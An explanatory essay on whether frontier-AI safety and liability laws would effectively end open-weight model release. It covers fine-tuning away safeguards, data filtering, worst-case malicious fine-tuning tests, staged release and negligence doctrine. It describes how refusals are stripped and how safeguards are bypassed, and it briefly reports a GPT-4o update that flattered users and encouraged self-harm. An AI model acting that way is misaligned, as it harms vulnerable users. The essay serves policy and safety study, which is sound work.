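# Whether frontier AI developer obligations would effectively end open-weight model release

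## The argument that safety duties rule out published weights

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, only through a service its developer controls. Since 2024, American legislators have drafted several laws that put safety duties on the companies training the most powerful models. Critics repeatedly object that a company that publishes its weights cannot meet such duties, so these laws would effectively ban open-weight release even without mentioning a ban.

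### Weights, access and copies

A model's weights, or parameters, are numbers. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, the machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard (2024) prints the first ten from Llama 3 70B, then among the strongest open models, and they begin 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004. To produce a reply, a program of under 300 lines multiplies the weights with other numbers that represent the user's words. Training sets the weights, which start out random. The model predicts the next word of a sentence, the training program adjusts every weight slightly to improve the prediction, and this repeats until the predictions are good. Training takes a great deal of computing, but it produces a file that can be copied for almost nothing.

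A company that sells access to a model keeps the weights on its own machines, and customers send text in and get text back. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says this lets a developer monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. (Safeguards are meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, and can be trained into it or placed around it.) The developer can't do any of this with a copy on somebody else's computer. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and cannot take it back. People download it more than three million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

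Anyone who has the weights can also train them further. Fine-tuning follows the same steps as the original training but takes far less computation because it starts from finished weights instead of random ones. Howard's example is Dolphin, a version of Qwen 2 72B that outsiders made with about 0.03% of the original training time. Qwen's answer to a question about Taiwan was that it "has never been a country", while Dolphin's described it as a sovereign state whose status is in dispute. The same technique removes safeguards, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* puts the number of text models fine-tuned for that purpose in the thousands. Lawmakers call the results derivative models, a term that usually covers plain copies as well as fine-tuned ones, though the exact definition varies by statute.

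A frontier developer is one whose model is big enough to be covered by one of these laws. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, and many laws add a test of revenue or spending. The recurring compute threshold is 10²⁶ operations. SB 1047, the California bill that set off the debate in 2024, combined it with a training cost of more than $100 million. The largest Llama model of that summer, with 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a little over a third of the threshold.

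### Five kinds of duty

Frontier laws and bills draw on five kinds of duty, and most combine several. The lightest is to publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how the developer will find and reduce catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, which followed SB 1047, relies mainly on this duty. According to Brookings, the framework must cover internal governance, incident response and the protection of unreleased weights against theft, and the developer must review it every year.

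The next duty is to test and report. SB 53 requires a developer to report publicly on a frontier model's capabilities before releasing or modifying the model. Other proposals add outside evaluators, or require developers to tell the government when something goes wrong. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, lists incident reporting among the duties in the SAFE AI Act, a federal bill.

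The duty to prevent unreasonable risk goes further by requiring developers to limit risk as well as disclose it. The final version of SB 1047 required "reasonable care", meaning the precautions a prudent developer would take in the circumstances, which is less than a guarantee that no harm follows. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required developers to put safeguards in place against unreasonable risks of mass harm and prohibited release where the safeguards fell short. In September 2026, US senators were debating whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

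Some bills require that someone be able to shut a model down. According to Kohler's (2024) summary in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, SB 1047 required developers to build and keep the ability to switch off every copy under their control. The SAFE AI Act would instead give the government emergency authority to stop a dangerous model.

Last, a law can make developers pay for harm after the fact, either only when they were careless or under strict liability, which applies regardless of care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported on a draft, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, proposes much stricter terms in its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill written for state legislatures to adopt that is not law anywhere. It would make frontier developers strictly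 liable for catastrophes, such as a hundred deaths or a billion dollars of property damage. For five years, a frontier developer that releases weights would be liable for all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any deployment of those weights or of any model derived from them.

### The argument in four premises

Critics rarely write the argument out in full. Put together from their texts, it runs like this:

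1. The law makes the original developer answer for harm that other people do with modified copies of its model.
2. A developer who has published weights cannot prevent that harm.
3. A duty that cannot be met works as a prohibition.
4. The developers covered by the law are the ones who would publish the strongest open models.

The conclusion is that the law is a de facto ban because it leaves covered developers no lawful or affordable way to publish weights, even though it does not explicitly forbid publication.

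Premise 1 is a claim about legal texts, so it may hold for some laws and not others. The model bill just described explicitly satisfies it. That bill also exempts everyone who is not a frontier developer, so a small team that stripped a model's safeguards would have no duties under it, although other laws could still apply to them. Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law, similarly objected that the RAISE Act put every obligation on the original developer and none on those who fine-tune or modify a model. His objection appears in the Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?* (2025), published on a technology-industry blog. The question is open where no statute settles it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it unclear who should be accountable when people modify open-weight models for harmful purposes.

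The second premise is technical and rests on the lost controls described above. It depends on the word "prevent". A developer can still test a model, or decide against releasing it, before it publishes the weights. It cannot intervene afterwards, and often it will not know that there is a reason to. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a developer loses the ability to observe or trace what a published model is finally used for.

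Critics defend the step from an impossible duty to a prohibition (premise 3) in two ways. Howard argues that it follows logically. Anyone can cheaply adapt a general-purpose model to any end, so no one can show that it is safe before release, and a law that requires such a showing means that frontier open models "can't be released at all". The second argument relies only on legal uncertainty. In July 2024, Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* drew an analogy to a hypothetical law requiring truck makers to certify that nobody will use their trucks for critical harms. No manufacturer could sign, because although trucks do a lot of good, some people have filled them with fertilizer and diesel fuel and blown them up. SB 1047 might or might not have allowed Meta to argue that a model's benefits outweighed a foreseeable risk. When a law has several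 possible readings, some of them ruinous for the company, its lawyers will advise against releasing the weights.

A duty to pay for harm fits premise 3 less well, since a developer can always comply by paying. For this duty, the argument has to be that the possible bill is more than any company will risk for a product it gives away. This is why the definition of a de facto ban includes the word "affordable".

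Premise 4 depends on who publishes strong models, and that has changed. In the SB 1047 debate, everyone had Meta in mind, whose next Llama models looked likely to cross the threshold. By October 2026, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) was describing Chinese labs as the global default for open-weight AI. These labs are not automatically outside American law. Ebers points out that the RAISE Act applied to any frontier model made available to New York residents, wherever its developer had trained it.

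The argument applies most directly to the duties to prevent unreasonable risk and to pay for harm. A parallel version applies to shutdown duties, with "switch off" in place of "prevent". The argument in this form does not apply to a duty to publish a framework or a test report, because a developer can publish both and then release the weights.

### Who has made the argument, and what they want to protect

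The phrase "de facto ban" predates SB 1047. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, warned that licensing and liability for downstream harm would probably harm developers of open models disproportionately. A companion post, AI as Normal Technology's *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, argued more strongly that making open developers liable for downstream harm, or requiring marks that identify AI-generated content, would lead to a de facto ban. The same reasoning applies to content marks as to liability, since a hosting company can mark everything its model produces, but someone running the model at home can remove the mark.

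In 2024 the debate reached California's legislature with SB 1047. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning pioneer, criticized the bill in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024), mostly for being vague. An early draft required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and Ng asked how a team could swear to the harms its model might enable when leading researchers disagree about them. Ng also worried that a jury might decide years later that precautions taken in good faith had not been "reasonable". Kohler reports that Fei-Fei Li of Stanford objected instead to the shutdown duty, arguing that few people would build on an open model that its maker might have to switch off. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, answered that the aim was never to shut down open source, and pointed to amendments that limited key requirements to models the developer controls.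 The bill passed both houses, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

According to Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, the Trump administration had considered banning or limiting open-weight models, mainly Chinese ones, and the chip maker Nvidia organised an open letter in protest. The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated 24 July 2026 and lists more than 200 companies and organisations as signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. OpenAI and Google signed some days after its publication.

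The signatories concede premise 2 almost in full. They write that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They deny that prohibition is the right response and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". But they do not discuss any particular duty of care or liability rule, so the letter is better evidence of what the industry values than of what it thinks a given statute would do.

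The signatories value published weights because startups and universities can build on an advanced model without training one, customers can keep their data and avoid being tied to a single supplier, and competition spreads beyond model developers to cloud services, chips and applications. They also argue that published weights help security, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and many outsiders will find flaws that a closed company misses. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and Bommasani, 2024) gave a similar list two years earlier, with more emphasis on science and on spreading decisions about AI among more people. Howard adds that researchers need a model's weights to study its inner workings properly.

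Anthropic, which has published no open-weight models, did not sign. A few days later it said that it also opposed blanket bans, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported. Masnick accused Anthropic of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good", repeating the charge of a de facto ban, this time against a company's policy position. By early December, three federal bills that would let the government block dangerous models were under consideration, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

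### How much would end

People who say that a law "bans open source" can mean three different things. The broadest claim is that all open-weight release would end. The 2023 warning about a de facto ban comes closest to this claim, because it named kinds of policy but no model size. The claim is much harder to make against a law with a high compute threshold. Wiener's standard reply to it was that nearly all open-source developers would face no requirements under SB 1047.

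That reply does not rebut the narrower claim that release at the frontier would end. Howard argues that small models would stay free, but that past the threshold only closed commercial models would be available, and application developers would have to pay for them or fall behind. Understanding AI said only that the bill could create the same split market, with strong proprietary models and much weaker open ones.

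The mildest claim is that safety duties would make release more expensive. Much of Ng's case concerns this expense, since many open-source contributors have no revenue to pay the lawyers, consultants and auditors they would need. Ng expected that some developers would hire this help and others would hold back their most advanced products. Developers of closed models would also have compliance costs, so this is an argument about open weights only if the burden is shown to be heavier for those who publish them.

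Some defenders of SB 1047 accepted that it might stop certain releases and did not object to that. "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped," the writer Zvi Mowshowitz told Understanding AI. He was describing a conditional restriction, which stops the release of a model, open or closed, only if it is found too dangerous. On paper, the RAISE Act of June 2025 was also conditional, barring release only where unreasonable risk remained. Critics who argue that such obligations would effectively end open-weight release reply that published weights can never meet the condition for release, because no test beforehand can rule out what others will later modify the model to do.

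## What a developer can control before and after publishing weights

Premise 2 of the argument, that a developer cannot prevent the harm others do with modified copies of its weights, is very nearly true after publication. Before publication, though, the developer decides what the model learns, how hard its safeguards are to remove and whether anyone else gets the weights. Since 2025, researchers have measured how much developers can achieve through these decisions.

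### Controls that end with publication

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this with gpt-oss, an open-weight model, for which OpenAI could only have published a corrected version. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that fixes to an open-weight model work only where downstream developers choose to adopt them. Someone misusing the old version has no reason to switch.

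A developer that publishes weights also loses a host's power to monitor customers and cut them off. It can publish filters that screen requests and replies along with the weights, and honest businesses will find them useful, but anyone who runs the model can turn them off. Licence terms are a weak substitute. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's open-weight models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly prohibited this.

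The refusals that a developer trains into a model remain in the published weights, but they are easy to remove. OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reduced gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero without hurting its general abilities, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Since the model's release, outsiders have produced hundreds of variants with the safeguards deliberately removed, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Fine-tuning on harmless data also sometimes weakens safeguards without the user noticing.

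Size offers some protection because the largest open-weight models need a lot of computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore expects the risk from them to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But if even one such group removes a model's safeguards, it can publish the modified model for people with much less skill to download.

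A few tools remain after release. Developers can embed marks in the weights that help trace a derivative model to its source, although a determined person can defeat them. Hosting platforms can take down variants that break their rules, if they can find them among the enormous number of uploads. These measures help people learn about misuse or make it less convenient, but they don't restore the developer's ability to stop it.

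### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A refusal suppresses an ability that the model still has, and an attacker can try to uncover it. If the model never acquired the ability, the attacker must supply the missing knowledge. This is the reason for filtering training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most frontier developers already do basic filtering.

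In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested how well filtering training data holds up under attack. They compiled a list of terms typical of papers on biology with both peaceful and hostile uses, and flagged every training document containing at least two. Their strong filter dropped all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training text. A weaker filter used a small classifier in the last phase of training to keep flagged documents that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. The team then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without the filters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

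The researchers tested what the models had learned with a public set of questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. When the models had to judge each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. They matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge and reasoning.

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the relevant papers, over up to 10,000 training steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by the best post-training methods.

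Ten times may not be enough. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect good training material to be the main obstacle. They took their documents and questions from a benchmark project that cost more than $200,000. Dangerous documents should be harder to assemble than these harmless substitutes, but nobody has measured how much harder.

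Filtering also failed in one test. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still use it when given the text, and many models now come with search tools. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool could find the text without any model, which limits how much the model adds. An additional safeguard stopped the models from using the supplied text, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers also fine-tuned the model.

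The method works best on precise facts that come from a small part of the training text. It does little about toxic language or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, since neither depends on specialist knowledge. Hacking is a harder case because the skills for attacking and defending a system overlap so closely that *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists separating them as an open question.

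The effect of filtering also depends on how thoroughly it is done. OpenAI filtered hazardous text out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without halving the biology data. With refusals removed from both, the two did about equally well on biology. Because about half the data in those datasets remained, this doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, but it does make a developer's statement that it filtered the data poor evidence by itself that the filtering worked. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the frontier developers who mentioned filtering had said precisely what they removed or how they checked the effect.

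There is less evidence for models trained on biological sequences than for those trained on text. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. Outsiders improved some of its hazardous abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody can tell how effective the filter was before the fine-tuning.

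### Putting dangerous knowledge in removable parts

A developer that filters virology out of a model's training data also makes that knowledge unavailable to vaccine researchers. It could train one version with virology and another without, but a second training run at frontier scale is extremely expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic, proposes a way to get both versions from a single run.

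One method adds small modules to each layer of the network, one for each sensitive subject, alongside the large core that processes every text. When the model trains on a text labelled as virology, the virology module always learns from it, but the core learns from only some of these texts. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in the module. After training, the developer can delete the module, which removes most of that knowledge.

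The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four removable subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. The researchers also trained five separate models on filtered data for comparison, at five times the cost. The modular model performed close to all five, both on the subjects it kept and on those it had lost. Across sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the loss of the removed subjects was more pronounced in larger models, a favourable trend for frontier developers.

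The method had a clear advantage when labels were missing. In one test the researchers labelled only half of the training data, as might happen with text from the web. They measured how much a model retained of a removed subject as the share of a full training run that an ordinary model would need to predict text on that subject equally well. The figure was 85% for conventional filtering, because so much unlabelled material had slipped through, and 60% for the modular model. Part of that 60% reflects general skill at predicting English, which also helps a model predict a virology paper.

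Roland and colleagues tested a small attack, which they describe as a limited adversary. They fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what *Deep Ignorance* used. Deleting modules resisted this attack about as well as filtering did, and far better than methods that try to erase knowledge after training. A better-funded attacker should recover some of the removed knowledge. The researchers have not tested the method on frontier-size models or checked whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

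*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts. The developer steers hazardous knowledge into particular experts and removes them before publishing the weights, while authorised users get the full model. A company could then publish an open-weight model and still sell the sensitive abilities through a service it controls, so it would lose less revenue by making the release safer. Anthropic, in its July 2026 statement against blanket bans on open weights, cited modular training as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

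### Making safeguards harder to undo

Filtering and modular design require changes to the most expensive stage of training. Many researchers have instead tried to make the safeguards in a finished model harder to remove. Developers of these methods often report that the safeguards withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that when other researchers attack them, the best fail after several hundred fine-tuning steps, compared with a few dozen for ordinary safeguards. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

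In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, one of the strongest of these methods quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on encyclopedia text unrelated to biology. The same training didn't change the filtered models. It seems that an erased subject often remains in the weights and can be restored with a little more training.

A newer approach intervenes earlier, while the model is being trained. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered data and periodically applied updates that made them worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject. They used medical papers as a harmless test case. With a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as they would have needed after filtering alone. If this carried over to large models and hazardous subjects, it would be a big improvement. However,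 one billion parameters is tiny by current standards, and the method only increases the amount of text an attacker needs, so an attacker with enough text could still succeed.

Enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can realistically aim only to make removing them slow and expensive.

### Testing a worst-case version

A developer who can't stop people from modifying a model can modify it first and test the results. OpenAI accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that properly testing an open-weight model means testing a reasonable range of the changes a malicious party could make.

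Wallace and colleagues tested how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss. They assumed a technically skilled group that could collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods to remove the model's refusals, then to make one version as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. They compared both versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

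The biology version improved a lot, partly because it no longer refused. It still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, leading by one point on the exception, and it remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On tests run by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it roughly equalled o3 and beat the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 by three to five points. The hacking version barely improved. The researchers trained it on 264 competition puzzles, and its gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, both it and o3 failed every task unless the researchers gave them hints. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that neither version reached "High", and the company published the weights.

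Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give rival open-weight models the same malicious training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. But they also note that their datasets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not try putting the filtered biology documents back, so a real attacker might get further than they did. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI set the standard, ran the test and made the decision with no outside oversight.

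Even so, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, published in March 2026, identified no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting anything comparable.

Howard's objection that no test can rule out later misuse is correct if taken literally. A worst-case test only estimates how far a skilled attacker with a given budget could get using the methods available at the time. Methods improve, and if a repeat test a year later gives a bad result, a closed developer can act on it, while a developer that has published the weights can only warn people. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore recommends treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

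### Releasing in stages

A developer can also delay the decision to publish weights. It can offer a model first to selected testers, then to everyone through a hosted service, and publish the weights only after seeing how people use it. Until it publishes them, it keeps all the controls of a closed developer.

The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) says it did so because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. Z.ai reported a score of 84.5 on a test of finding vulnerabilities, up from 77.2 for the model's predecessor and just ahead of Anthropic's closed model Fable 5, at 83.8. On a test of exploiting such flaws, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4, although the best closed models still scored higher. A year earlier, a model that OpenAI had deliberately trained for hacking failed on every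 simulated network in its tests.

At first only trusted partners had access to GLM-5.3, as *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reported. Z.ai released the weights on 28 August, after what it described as two additional weeks of safety evaluation. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said it was the first time to their knowledge that a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Concordia is not a neutral observer, since it later wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Z.ai, and that document presents GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice.

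The delay had some value because it gave defenders two weeks to use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software before criminals could download it. But two of the protections that Z.ai said it had added, screening risky requests and monitoring the model's work, depend on a host. Only the training to reject malicious tasks went out with the weights, and others can remove that kind of safeguard. The licence does not make up for this, because it requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

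Staged release is most useful when the developer is prepared to stop partway. The framework by Concordia and Z.ai sorts models into three zones: green models can be fully published, yellow models get restricted or gradual access, and red models have their release suspended. Concordia and Z.ai acknowledge that if a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can't reverse the release and everyone else has to adapt.

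### Closed models escape control too

Defenders of open weights reply that closed developers have less control than they appear to. Several sell fine-tuning, which customers can use to override a hosted model's safeguards, and developers cannot yet reliably detect harmful training data that has been disguised. Users also prompt closed models into answering questions they are supposed to refuse. Wallace and colleagues therefore compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to estimate what a persistent user could get out of o3.

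Someone who steals a closed model's weights can do everything that a person who downloads open weights can, and the developer has just as little control afterwards. Distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs, doesn't require a break-in. Anthropic says that distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch and can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it. The original developer can't control the resulting model, and the competitor often publishes its weights.

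The reply is right that closed developers cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse their models, so a law that demanded such a guarantee would be impossible for them to meet as well. It is less convincing as a claim that open and closed release are equivalent. A company that discovers abuse of its fine-tuning service can delete the modified model and ban the customer. It can also cut off accounts that appear to be copying its model on a large scale, and spend money on protecting its weights from theft. Someone who distills a closed model also has to pay to train a new and usually weaker one, while someone who downloads open weights gets the original model.

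### Preventing misuse and limiting what a copy can do

"Prevent" in premise 2 can mean stopping particular people from misusing particular copies, or limiting what any copy can do, whoever has it and however they modify it. The first requires someone who can see how a copy is being used and intervene. Publishing the weights ends that ability, and no experiment from 2025 or 2026 offers a way to restore it. An open-weight developer can work on the second through the training data and the design of the model, and can check the result with a worst-case test.

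How well such limits work depends on the danger. The results for specialised biological knowledge are encouraging, but they come from models much smaller than those that frontier laws cover, and from harmless substitutes for the real material. If a worst-case test shows that even a hostile expert can't get dangerous help from the model, the developer has dealt with much of the risk without controlling any copies. Whether that would be legally sufficient depends on the standard of care the law sets.

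The evidence is weaker for hacking. Roland and colleagues made cybersecurity one of their removable subjects, but they measured how well their small models predicted the text of papers on it, not whether the models could break into a computer. They also warn that a clean separation may be impossible where a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one. GLM-5.3 is useful to the defenders Z.ai wants as customers because it is skilled at finding flaws, so a version without that skill would be a different product. In such cases, the developer can only decide whether and when to publish the weights.

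## Guarantees, reasonable care and liability without fault

Premise 3 is that a duty nobody can meet works as a prohibition. This is hard to dispute, but it supports the critics' argument only if frontier laws contain such duties. Legislators can choose among four standards of safety, and only one requires something impossible.

### Four standards

Under a guarantee, the developer must ensure, or certify beforehand, that its model will not cause or enable serious harm. Any chance of misuse violates the guarantee, however useful the model is. No model, open or closed, could meet this standard. SB 1047 originally required assurance, but its author later replaced that requirement with reasonable care.

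A ban on unreasonable risk prohibits a company from releasing a model if the remaining risk is too high, even if the company has taken every available precaution. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, written by supporters of the bill, defines an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable". This definition gives engineers little guidance, but it does mean that some risk is acceptable.

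Reasonable care judges only the developer's conduct, so a company that took it has not broken the rule even if a disaster follows.

Under strict liability, a developer may publish whatever it likes but must pay for the harm that follows, however careful it was. Tech Policy Press's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* gives the example of blasting with dynamite. Tunnels and mines require blasting, but even a careful crew can't be sure where all the debris will land, so the law makes whoever does the blasting pay for the damage.

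Premise 3 is therefore sound for guarantees. The other standards can also stop releases, but only for some models or companies. Reasonable care deserves the closest look because it is the default rule of American injury law and applies even without new legislation.

### How a negligence claim works

Negligence is injuring someone by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. A company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. Lawfare, a legal-affairs site, concludes that frontier developers already face a considerable risk of liability if they are careless in developing, storing or releasing a system.

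SB 1047's supporters argued in their summary that developers could already be liable for failing to take reasonable care, and that the bill only made this duty clearer. This is a good answer to the claim that a reasonable-care statute amounts to a ban, since Meta and others published weights for years under the same duty. But a statute can add to the duty, as SB 1047 would have done by letting California's attorney general go to court over an imminent threat before anyone was hurt.

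Giving a model away doesn't remove the duty. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, traces the contrary belief to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine under which charities could not be sued. Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, compares donated code with donated food and blood. The common law makes no exception for a donor's generosity, but legislatures have given donors limited protection and could do the same for people who publish weights. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would protect any frontier developer, open or closed, that published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The developer would be liable for critical harms only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly.

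The misuse that worries legislators is usually a crime committed by a stranger, but the criminal's guilt doesn't automatically clear the developer of liability. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a study of how American injury law applies to these models, cites a rule from the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of the case law. Under that rule, a crime does not excuse someone whose conduct was careless because such a crime was likely. In 2008 Florida's Supreme Court held that anyone who keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against a thief using it to kill.

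Courts are much more reluctant to impose liability when the conduct is ordinary commerce. They have ruled that car dealers need not check whether customers have driving licences, and they hesitate to let juries decide whether a gun shop should have screened its customers better. A judge who thinks allowing such a claim would do too much damage to useful activity can end the case by ruling that there was no duty.

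A publisher of weights resembles a gun shop in that it supplies a lawful and useful thing to strangers. It also resembles the keeper of anthrax in that it may be able to foresee mass deaths, though it hands the weights over deliberately instead of losing them to a thief. Ramakrishnan finds that courts tend to uphold the duty in theft cases when the harm is highly foreseeable and especially severe. A publisher whose own tests showed serious danger would therefore be in a weak position, while one whose model helps people write code or send emails faster should be fairly safe.

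Victims have more difficulty proving causation when the model was published. They have to show that the attacker used this model and would have failed without it. They also have to connect the injury to the developer's carelessness, for example by showing that a test the developer skipped would have led it to hold the model back. A company that hosts a model may have logs of what the attacker asked, but it has no logs when the attacker runs a downloaded copy. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse reason to prefer the riskier kind of release.

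Judges sometimes make causation easier to prove. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. Even so, losing control over its weights makes a developer less likely to be held liable, as well as less able to prevent misuse.

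### Weighing the cost of a precaution

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed breach as a formula, in a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour. A precaution is required when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. The burden includes benefits that the public would lose, because the law weighs a risk against the social usefulness of the conduct and not just against the defendant's profit.

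In a hypothetical case, a company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Withholding them would cost the public $200 million in benefits, which is B. If someone used the weights to cause a catastrophe, the loss would be $100 billion. P is the probability that publication adds to the existing risk. The expected loss from publication exceeds B when P is above 0.2%, the point at which P × $100 billion equals $200 million. The company would earn only $5 million from the release because it is giving the model away.

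| Added probability of catastrophe | Expected harm | Under reasonable care | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $10 million | May publish: the $200 million public benefit is larger | Withholds: it expects to pay $10 million and earn $5 million |
| 1% | $1 billion | Must withhold: the expected harm is five times the benefit | Withholds: it expects to pay $1 billion and earn $5 million |

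When the added probability is 0.01%, publication leaves the public $190 million better off on average, but under strict liability the company would not publish, because it would pay for all the harm and receive only a fortieth of the benefit. It would go ahead if it instead sold access to the same model for $50 million at the same risk. Strict liability therefore deters developers who give their models away the most, even if the law doesn't mention open weights.

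Reasonable care applies to smaller precautions too. Suppose the company could halve the 0.01% risk by spending $3 million on filtering its training data. That would prevent $5 million in expected harm, so skipping the filtering would be careless, even though publishing the model was justified.

If the company could instead offer the model through a hosted service and preserve $150 million of the benefit, the public would lose only $50 million if the weights were withheld. Publishing would then be unreasonable if it raised the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.05 percentage points compared with hosting. A developer that takes reasonable care may therefore be able to sell access to a model but not publish its weights. This puts open weights at a real disadvantage because of the difference in risk.

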